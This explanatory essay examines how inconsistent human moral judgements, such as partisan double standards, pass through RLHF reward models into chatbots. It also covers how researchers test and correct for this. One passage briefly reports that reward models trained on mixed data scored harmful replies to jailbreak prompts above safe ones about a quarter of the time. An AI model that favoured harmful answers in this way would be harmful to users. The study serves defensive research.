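In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. Some statements were general principles and others concerned current controversies, such as whether governments should be free to monitor email. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue lifted off part of the survey and exposed reversed versions of two statements. The ratings did not change, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to have supported it. The researchers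 then asked participants to explain their answers.

Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals of their answers, and just over half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some participants may have had no settled opinion, and they had good evidence from the page that they had chosen the answer they were defending. Even so, people can evidently give sincere, fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their original answers.

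People shown their own inconsistency may not always find a justification for it. Participants in choice blindness studies had to defend one position at a time, which is much easier than justifying two verdicts that seem to conflict. Most people couldn't justify such a pair of verdicts when Cushman and colleagues asked them about ratings that followed the intention principle.

An invented distinction may still be a good one. The shopper may only now have realised that many other people could save the distant child, but that fact could be relevant. A critic can test whether she accepts it as a reason by asking her to imagine ten idle bystanders around the pond. If she still condemns the man for walking past, the number of other possible rescuers can't be what excused her.

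### Is inconsistency sometimes admirable?

People don't always disapprove of someone who treats similar cases differently. Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, asked 296 Americans to rate four characters who comment on two bad dishes. Kate, who cooked one, takes criticism well, while Amy, who cooked the other, takes it badly. The table shows the ratings for each character, on scales from 1 to 7.

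| Comments | Moral character | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| False praise for both | 5.21 | 3.70 |
| Truth for Kate, false praise for Amy | 5.06 | 4.19 |
| Truth for both | 4.77 | 5.53 |
| False praise for Kate, truth for Amy | 3.73 | 3.38 |

The character who lied only to Amy received a higher moral rating than the one who told both women the truth. This was probably because of kindness, since the moral score included ratings of how empathetic and how peaceful the characters were. The two did not differ significantly on the single scale from bad to good. In a second study, 59 per cent of people choosing someone to judge their own cooking wanted the consistently honest character, and 15 per cent wanted the selective one. When the choice was for a cook who took criticism badly, 52 per cent still chose the honest character, and the share choosing the selective one rose to 19 per cent.

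Cantarero and Białek conclude that people accept inconsistency when it suits the needs of those affected. But the selective character is inconsistent only in that she doesn't always tell the truth. She can point to a difference between Kate and Amy that many people would accept as relevant. The character who praised Kate and criticised Amy varied her honesty just as much, but for no apparent reason, and participants rated her lowest for both morality and trustworthiness.

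## What an AI system learns from inconsistent human judgements

People who notice that two of their verdicts conflict can look for a relevant difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts. The data used to train an AI system on their verdicts usually doesn't include this reconsideration. Chatbot developers often show people, called raters, two answers to a question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a form of value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements.

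### How choices become scores

Developers most often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If the answers' scores are *s*(A) and *s*(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

The chance that a rater chooses option A over option B is a logistic function of the difference between the options' scores, so a lead of 1 point gives A a 73 per cent chance. Keswani and colleagues used a similar model to judge how hard the kidney choices were. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. If 90 per cent of raters choose A over B, A gets a lead of about 2.2 points, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1.

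The formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and depart from it only through random error, which is more common when the scores are close. This works fairly well for unsteady raters. Suppose raters think a lie is wrong whoever tells it, but slip 10 per cent of the time. They will prefer an answer that condemns the lie to one that excuses it 90 per cent of the time, whichever party the liar belongs to. Condemnation leads by 2.2 points in both cases, so the slips favour neither party.

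Slips can still look like favouritism if they are more common in one case than in another. If people slip 20 per cent of the time on one case and 5 per cent on the other, condemnation leads by 1.4 points in the first and 2.9 in the second.

### How a double standard becomes a preference

Suppose that raters excuse an act 70 per cent of the time when a political ally did it and 30 per cent of the time when an opponent did. If 80 per cent of raters support party X, they excuse X's politicians 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and its rival's politicians 38 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The reward model will score excusing X's politicians 0.49 points above condemning them, and excusing the rival's politicians 0.49 points below condemning them.

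Raters who all slightly preferred to excuse X's politicians, and were often careless, would have produced the same scores as two groups each favouring their own side. The reward model therefore represents the double standard as a value that everybody holds.

The table shows how the result depends on who the raters are. The last two columns apply if developers show each case to five randomly chosen raters and keep only the majority verdict.

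| Raters who support X | Excuse X's politician | Excuse the rival's | Majority excuses X's | Majority excuses the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 62% | 38% | 72% | 28% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 84% | 16% |

When 80 per cent of raters support X, majority voting widens the gap between the parties from 24 percentage points to over 40. Training the chatbot can widen it further. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would excuse all of X's politicians and condemn all of its rival's, a stricter double standard than any rater's. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, so the real effect should be milder.

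Recruiting equal numbers from each party removes the gap, but the reward model then gives equal scores to excusing the act and condemning it, which matches no rater's judgement. It may not match what the raters would think without their party loyalties either. If they would condemn the same act 70 per cent of the time in a politician with no party, then their only bias is leniency towards allies, and the balanced sample is too lenient towards everyone.

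### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's political party is one example, and her mood or understanding of the instructions could be others. They write the value of an answer *a* as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context, and work out what the Bradley–Terry method learns when *z* varies from one choice to the next.

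With unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the learned scores provably rank answers by their Borda count. This is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. The resulting ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters support a politician who lied, 40 per cent oppose him, and a chatbot could give three answers about the lie.

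| Answer | Supporters' ranking | Opponents' ranking | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse the lie | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Criticise it mildly | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Call for his prosecution | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer the excuse to mild criticism, but mild criticism gets the highest score because it wins the other 40 per cent of those comparisons and all of its comparisons with prosecution. If the developers had left out the answer about prosecution, the excuse would have come first. How the reward model learns to rank two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers include.

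Raters may also gain by lying. If the supporters claimed to prefer prosecution to mild criticism, the average for mild criticism would fall to 40 per cent and the excuse would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of value from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of the choices favour leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, the average user would lose 0.4 points, but everyone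 would make the same choices.

No method that uses only the choices can tell these two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but a double standard doesn't, because its effect depends on whose politician the answer is about.

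They then tested whether conflicting human judgements carry over into a real reward model. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. Each model then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

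| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time, apparently because harmful responses often looked more helpful than refusals. The researchers controlled which judgements went into each reward model, so this is good evidence that the conflict in the judgements caused the conflict in the scores. However, the conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the result doesn't show how strongly a reward model would learn a double standard.

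### Is loyalty a value or a bias?

Even if the developers recorded each rater's party and collected as many choices as they liked, they would see only that each party's supporters favour their own side, not whether they do so because they value loyalty or because they value fairness but fall short of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by two things, a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). If a voter always excuses allies and condemns opponents, all of these descriptions fit:

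- she values loyalty and acts on it perfectly;
- she values impartiality, but a bias towards allies distorts her verdicts;
- she values nothing, and gives these verdicts out of blind habit;
- she values disloyalty, and always does the opposite of what she values.

The proof is that one can pair any set of values with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, so no amount of observation can rule out any set of values. An AI system that tried to serve the voter using only this evidence could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

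Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any description that fits the voter, applying the planner to the values gives her behaviour, so the description can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. "Blind habit" is the behaviour plus a few instructions, so it is about as simple as a fitting description can be. Reversing both the values and the planner adds very little to the program's length, so a sensible description and its opposite are about equally simple.

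The sensible description of human judgement is probably more complex than one that treats it as blind habit, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it.

Value learning may still be possible despite their result. People infer each other's values every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even a weak assumption, such as that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they value, rules out the disloyal voter. But developers need to know whether a double standard reflects loyalty as a value or loyalty as a bias, and this assumption doesn't help them decide.

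Developers could ask a voter whether a politician's party should affect her moral verdicts. Her answer is also behaviour, though, and using it to correct her verdicts assumes that her stated principles reveal her values better than her verdicts do. This seems reasonable if she holds to the principle on reflection, but it is a moral assumption that the developers have to supply.

### Do raters have preferences to learn?

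Both results assume that a choice reflects something a rater values, however imperfectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this first. They divide raters' responses into four kinds:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no view and answers because someone asked;
- constructed preferences, which she puts together on the spot from whatever stands out;
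- measurement artefacts, where she misreads the task or the task is badly designed;
- genuine preferences, which reflect her values or tastes, though she may not have fully settled them.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a scale up to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same message differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

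These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Classifying them also required a judgement about whether anyone could reasonably have a preference about the content. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. The main text reports gaps of at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items, but an appendix gives 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs, apparently with the same similarity threshold.

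The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

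### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests.

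Both figures probably overstate the effect of the filter. If two halves of a group differ by 13.2 points, removing one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6. The majority verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most had given a rating above 50. According to the appendix, the verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent) changed when the simulation used only the more consistent half. Another 11 changed when it used only the less consistent half. The total is 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine the changes from both filters.

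Removing half of the raters at random would also have changed some verdicts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, where a small shift can reverse a majority.

The measure of inconsistency has a more basic problem. Li and colleagues varied the requests from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different ratings within a theme. Someone who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for encouragement to self-harm has noticed an important difference, but the gap between those ratings raises her measured inconsistency.

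Repeating or rewording questions is a better test of unsteadiness, but it can't detect a stable double standard. A partisan who always excuses allies and always condemns opponents gives the same answers every time, so she passes. Removing unsteady raters can also make the combined judgements more biased. Suppose half of the raters are such partisans, all supporting party X, and the other half are impartial but waver, excusing either party's politicians 50 per cent of the time. Together they excuse party X's politicians 75 per cent of the time and its rival's 25 per cent. Without the waverers, the figures are 100 per cent and zero.

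Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes every test of consistency, even if the developers meant something else. Their measure of variation within a theme might flag the partisan, because she rates similar lies very differently, but it would also flag someone who saw a relevant difference between the lies.

Filtering would probably also leave most political disagreement in place. Li and colleagues found that more liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while Ghafouri and colleagues found that politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether their filter leads to a better reward model. A reward model can't learn much from raters whose answers keep changing, for the same reason that the kidney-allocation models predicted such people poorly.

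### How steady are current language models?

Researchers can test the verdicts of language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way as people's. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions twice a day for 30 days to four chatbots: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the last at two effort settings. The chatbots scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country.

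The Claude models gave the same action scores with opposite signs on the same day in less than 1 per cent of cases, Mistral in 2.3 per cent and Gemini in almost 4 per cent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed 14 per cent of their verdicts after a week, but the delays and questions were very different. After 25 days, the Claude and Gemini scores had moved by about half a point on average. Much of that change appeared by the second day, when the order of the 40 actions also changed, so these chatbots seem to show a mild order effect too.

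A chatbot that gives steady answers can still be partisan. All the chatbots ranked the four administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Joe Biden's, −0.67 for those of Donald Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. But these averages can't show a double standard, because the presidents did different things, and the same problem arises when comparing judgements of two real scandals.

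Models may be less consistent when the form of the question changes. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave 1,079 dilemmas to older models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. Each dilemma came with six possible actions, which appealed to values such as care, authority or sanctity. GPT-4o seldom chose the sanctity option when offered all six, but agreed with it comparatively often when it appeared alone. Llama-3-70b often chose the authority option when offered several, but rejected it when it was the only one offered.

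These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone can approve of an action and still prefer another, or choose the least bad of six actions but reject it when free to refuse all six. But the answers show that a developer who asks only one form of the question may get a misleading picture of a model's values.

Random variation in a model's judgements is easy to measure, because researchers can ask the same question many times without boredom affecting the answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers repeated 200 unaltered stories about everyday conflicts to separate random changes in the verdicts from changes caused by editing a story.

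### Swapping the countries

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for a group double standard. It uses pairs of imaginary conflicts in which one country commits a crime against another, with the countries swapped and every other fact kept the same. Seven models classified the crime, rated its severity and argued for each side. The models were Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.7.

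Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of responses from 0 (no difference in treatment) to 15. It looked at loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards and who got the blame. Hiding the countries' names barely changed its scores, and on randomly chosen pairs its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human judges.

Any two long responses differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues compared countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with controls such as France and Germany or two fictional countries. All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The extra difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. They also tested rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries. For countries in conflict or tension, the swap produced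 1.24 points more difference than the rewording did.

The scores count differences in either direction, so a high score doesn't mean that a model always favours the same country. Some of the difference also came from rejections of the story's premise. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 per cent of the conflict and tension pairs, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Excluding premise rejections lowered its average score for those pairs from 4.96 to 3.27.

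The prior-belief objection applies here too, because a model may rate a Taiwanese invasion of China as unlikely. When the models were instructed to accept the premise, both Qwen3.5 models and MiniMax-M2.7 became more even-handed. Differences remained even in pairs where neither response refused the task or rejected the premise, but these could reflect the models' prior beliefs about motives that the story left open.

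### Do models get their double standards from people?

The measurements on finished language models don't show where the unevenness came from. Jotautaitė and colleagues believe the models they tested absorbed similar values from training data and from being developed in Western countries, but they did not test this. Abboud and colleagues list possible causes, including associations learned in training, the plausibility of a story and the developers' safety policies.

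Even if human writing causes a model's inconsistent judgements, that writing may not be biased. News reports describe Russia and Ukraine differently partly because the two countries have done different things. A model could learn accurate facts from such reports and then apply them to an imaginary war where they are irrelevant.

Developers' choices may also matter. Both Qwen3.5 models were more uneven in stories about China than in their other conflict and tension pairs, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. Their developer is Chinese, but MiniMax-M2.7, which also has a Chinese developer, showed at most a third of that effect. A model's country of origin therefore doesn't explain the effect on its own.

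The experiment with Anthropic's dataset is much better evidence of a human source, because the researchers varied the human judgements. A similar experiment could test for political double standards. Researchers would train one reward model on choices made by raters of whom 80 per cent support party X, and another on the same questions answered by equal numbers of raters from each party. They would give both models matched pairs that differ only in the politician's party. If only the first model favoured X's politicians, the raters' loyalties would be the likely cause.

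## Designing value learning for inconsistent judges

If raters' loyalties have given a reward model a double standard, the developer can recruit different raters, but that won't fix inconsistencies caused by slips or by the order of the questions. Each source of inconsistency requires a different change to the questions.

| Source of inconsistency | What to ask | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
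| Random error | Put the same question to the same rater again | Use her most frequent answer |
| Order and wording | Vary both at random | Average the versions and record how far the answers move |
| Group allegiance | Swap the groups and keep the act the same | Ask her to reconsider verdicts that differ |
| Factual belief | Ask what she thinks happened, and why | Make the facts clearer and ask again |
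| A distinction she accepts on reflection | Ask for the difference and try it on a new case | Keep both verdicts |

It matters that the same person answers the repeated questions. If a rater answers a question three times and slips 10 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of her answers is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three different raters would also cancel out each other's slips, but their majority would exaggerate any loyalty most of them shared. Repetition makes one rater's double standard easier to see but doesn't remove it.

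### Single verdicts

The easiest method is to collect raw verdicts on one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this method can completely miss a person's wish for equal treatment. They measure equal treatment as the share of matched pairs of cases in which a system gives corresponding answers, so whether one answer is fair depends on the answer to the matching case.

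Suppose a politician from party X and one from party Y tell the same lie, and a chatbot has to excuse or condemn each lie. A rater gives equal treatment a weight of 0.9 and loyalty to X a weight of 0.1.

| What the chatbot does | Equal treatment | Loyalty to X | Her overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Excuses both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Excuses X's politician only | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
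| Excuses Y's politician only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer asks her only about X's politician. To treat both politicians equally, the chatbot should excuse him if it excuses Y's politician and condemn him if it doesn't. She doesn't know which it does, so the two reasons cancel out and she answers according to her slight loyalty. The same happens when the developer asks about Y's politician. The developer concludes that she wants the chatbot to excuse only X's politician, an outcome she scores at 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover her wish for equal treatment from any number of such answers.

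The proof assumes that the rater gives equal weight to everything the chatbot might do elsewhere. A real rater might assume that the chatbot condemns liars, and her answer would then reveal something about equal treatment. But she probably wouldn't think about its other answers at all.

Forcing people to choose causes a separate problem. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing who should receive a scarce resource. When the undecided ones picked the candidate most like themselves, the system learned a rule that lost 2.6 per cent of the available value on average, but 39 per cent in the worst case. Adding an "I can't decide" option helped a lot. In one setting, it cut the average loss after 25 questions from 1.2 per cent to 0.03 per cent. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and tired raters might choose that option to save effort.

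### Matched cases together

A developer can avoid the first problem by showing each rater both politicians and asking for a verdict on each, because the rater then knows both answers. The studies of Chip and Tyrone and of collective blame suggest that people who notice that two cases match often judge them alike.

When raters compare similar conduct by two politicians, one an ally and one an opponent, their first verdict tends to determine the second. A rater who starts with the ally may excuse both, and one who starts with the opponent may condemn both. The developer should therefore vary which comes first and let raters revise either verdict. Some raters will also give matching answers to look fair. Having them judge a new pair of cases later, on separate days, would show whether the double standard returns. Even if it does, a rater may have been sincere, since people can believe in a rule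 and forget to apply it. In that case, the verdicts she gave when judging the two cases together would be the better guide to what she endorses.

### Reasons and principles

Matching verdicts don't show why a rater gave them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee designing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

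Participants' reasons differed in ways that their choices alone could easily hide. Some counted past drinking against a patient because he might damage the new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for his conduct. The two groups could agree about most patients and still disagree about one who gave up drinking years ago. Half of the participants also used cut-offs or similar rules. One said it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two, because losing a parent is terrible either way, so a model that adds a fixed amount for each child would misrepresent her view.

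Explaining a view can also change it. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Such changes are a problem for a developer who wants to record existing opinions. They are less of a problem for a developer who wants considered opinions, if the new opinions last.

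The reasons people give for their judgements are unreliable evidence too. The Swedish participants who defended reversed survey answers gave fluent reasons for views they had never expressed. Keswani and colleagues also found that people could rank the importance of different facts but couldn't give exact weights, and that some people confused the way they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Since interviews are expensive, Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short ones to surveys.

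Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. A rater could say that she wants equal treatment, which might never be clear from her individual verdicts. Flanigan and Si haven't tested this with people, and someone still has to turn the rater's words into a formula.

### What people would want if they knew more

Developers could also try to predict judgements that nobody has made yet. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where these idealised wishes agree.

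For a partisan voter, the AI would predict the verdict she would reach if she learned the facts, compared the two politicians and thought for as long as she needed. This is attractive because it respects her values without copying her mistakes. But nobody can check the prediction, because the idealised voter doesn't exist. A developer can only test predictions about smaller improvements in judgement, for example by predicting how a rater will revise her verdict after seeing the swapped case, and then showing her the case.

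The AI also needs to know which changes count as improvements. A wiser voter might be less loyal to her party, or might have better reasons for her loyalty. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the AI can't work this out from her behaviour without assuming something further about her values. Idealised people might still disagree, as Ann and Ben did when they reasoned in the same way about charity and reached different conclusions. If idealised people disagree about most political questions, the proposal gives the AI little to act on.

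### Several values kept apart

Instead of resolving such conflicts, a system can record them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own score and each group of people its own weights. With two values, a group's overall score for an action is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂,

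where *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how well the action serves each value, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the group's weights. To learn these, the algorithm asks each person which of two courses of action she prefers overall, and which better serves each value. It then sorts people with similar weights into groups.

In one simulation, 15 artificial firefighters gave different weights to following professional practice and to saving lives at all costs. The learned model matched about 97 per cent of their overall preferences in comparisons left out of its training. In a driving simulation with three values, it matched about 91 per cent. No humans took part, and all the artificial agents had the same definition of each value.

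A value learning method could treat honesty and loyalty as separate values. Suppose that condemning an ally's lie scores 1 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, and excusing it scores 0 for honesty and 1 for loyalty. A group that gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and loyalty 0.3 would condemn the lie, and a group that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 would excuse it. A developer who thought a chatbot should ignore party loyalty could set the loyalty weight to zero, and everyone could see that choice.

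The assumption that people agree on what values mean is less safe in politics. If partisans consider an ally's lie less dishonest than an opponent's, their bias enters the honesty score, and removing loyalty won't remove it. The model also scores each action separately, so it can't represent a wish to judge two cases the same way.

### What developers write down, and how they test it

Developers also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic says that it uses the document at several stages of training and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data.

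OpenAI has a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which contains some fixed rules and some defaults that users or developers can override. thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier version, in which taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from across the range of opinion were separate user-level instructions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes more specific aims, which are for Claude to use neutral terms, avoid volunteering political opinions and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. To test this, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for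 even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

These scores are only roughly comparable, because Claude had its usual instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Using Claude as the judge seems a smaller problem, since GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the pairs it checked. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

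OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It asks five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions.

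Both tests mainly vary the politics of the request, so they could miss a chatbot that writes equally good essays for both parties but judges the same lie more harshly from one party than from the other. Requiring equally strong evidence for both sides can also penalise an honest answer when one side has less evidence.

### From first question to training label

To find a double standard about conduct, a developer has to change who did the act. Suppose a state legislator tells voters that he voted to fund a local hospital. He actually voted against it, and he admits in a private email that he is lying to win votes. In one version he belongs to party X and in the other to party Y. Dana, a rater who supports X, goes through these steps:

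1. In a survey about many subjects, she says that a politician's party shouldn't affect how wrong a lie is, and that politicians from both parties lie equally often.
2. Over the next four weeks she judges one version a week, with different names and in a random order. She can answer "wrong", "excusable" or "can't decide". She excuses X's politician both times and condemns Y's both times.
3. She then says why she thinks each man lied. She accepts what the emails say.
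4. She sees both versions together, and the developer asks whether any difference justifies her verdicts. She says that X's politician belongs to a party that supports public hospitals.
5. The developer describes a politician from Y whose party also supports them. She wouldn't excuse him, so she gives up the reason and condemns both lies.
6. A month later she judges a new pair on separate days, so that the developer can see whether the change has lasted.

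If Dana slips 10 per cent of the time, each pair of answers in step 2 is nine times as likely under allegiance as under impartiality, as in the earlier calculation. The two pairs together are therefore 81 times as likely. Her answers in steps 1 and 3 make it unlikely that different factual beliefs or an open principle of loyalty explain her judgements.

The training label says that condemning the lie is better than excusing it in both versions, and that the two verdicts should match. The developer also keeps her original answers, so that other people can check the revision. The label would be different if she had responded differently in steps 3 to 5:

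| Rater's response | Training label |
|---|---|
| Names a difference and applies it to both parties | Keep both verdicts and add the difference to the case description |
| Says that party loyalty should count | Keep both verdicts and record loyalty as her reason |
| Still can't decide | Record indecision and don't force a choice |
| Doesn't believe the stated facts | Leave the case out and rewrite it |

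To use the information that two verdicts should match, a developer can change how the reward model learns. Let *m*(X) be the score for condemning X's politician minus the score for excusing him, and define *m*(Y) in the same way. Training normally minimises a measure of how badly the scores fit raters' choices. The developer can add the penalty

λ(*m*(X) − *m*(Y))²,

where a larger λ makes unequal treatment more costly. The penalty doesn't determine what the shared verdict should be. With the earlier raters, 80 per cent of whom supported X, *m*(X) was −0.49 and *m*(Y) was 0.49. A large penalty would simply bring both to zero, and the model would be indifferent between condemning the lie and excusing it. Revised verdicts like Dana's are needed to move both above zero.

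A developer with a large dataset could apply the six steps to a sample, since they are too many for every item, and run a simpler identity-swap audit on the rest. For each training question about a politician's conduct, new raters would each judge either the original or a copy with the party changed. The developer should analyse each party's supporters separately, because opposite loyalties cancel out when the raters are evenly split. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, the audit needs about 100 independent judgements of each version, and for a gap of 5 points it needs about 1,600.

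### Prejudice and oversimplification

A chatbot could pass every identity-swap test by ignoring who did the act. It would then treat a judge who misstates the law in court the same as a man who makes the same mistake in a pub. The test therefore needs some pairs of cases in which raters found no relevant difference on reflection, and others in which they defended one. A model that has copied prejudice will give different verdicts on too many of the pairs with no relevant difference, while a model that follows an overly simple rule will give the same verdict on too many of the others.

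In the kidney interviews, almost all participants said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant to who should receive a kidney. If the recipient's race changes a model's choice, the developer has good reason to treat that as an error.

It is harder to decide whether a model should use criminal records. Some participants thought that serious violent crimes should count against a patient. Others considered them medically irrelevant, or worried that using them would worsen existing systemic bias. A rule that only medical facts count would erase a distinction that some people sincerely defend. But if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that uses criminal records would disadvantage that group even without data on group membership. Changing a patient's race while keeping his record the same wouldn't reveal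 this. The developer would also have to compare how often patients from each group receive a kidney, and find out the reasons for any difference.

### Who decides which differences count?

Letting each rater decide works for a personal assistant, but a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, so somebody has to choose a common rule when raters disagree.

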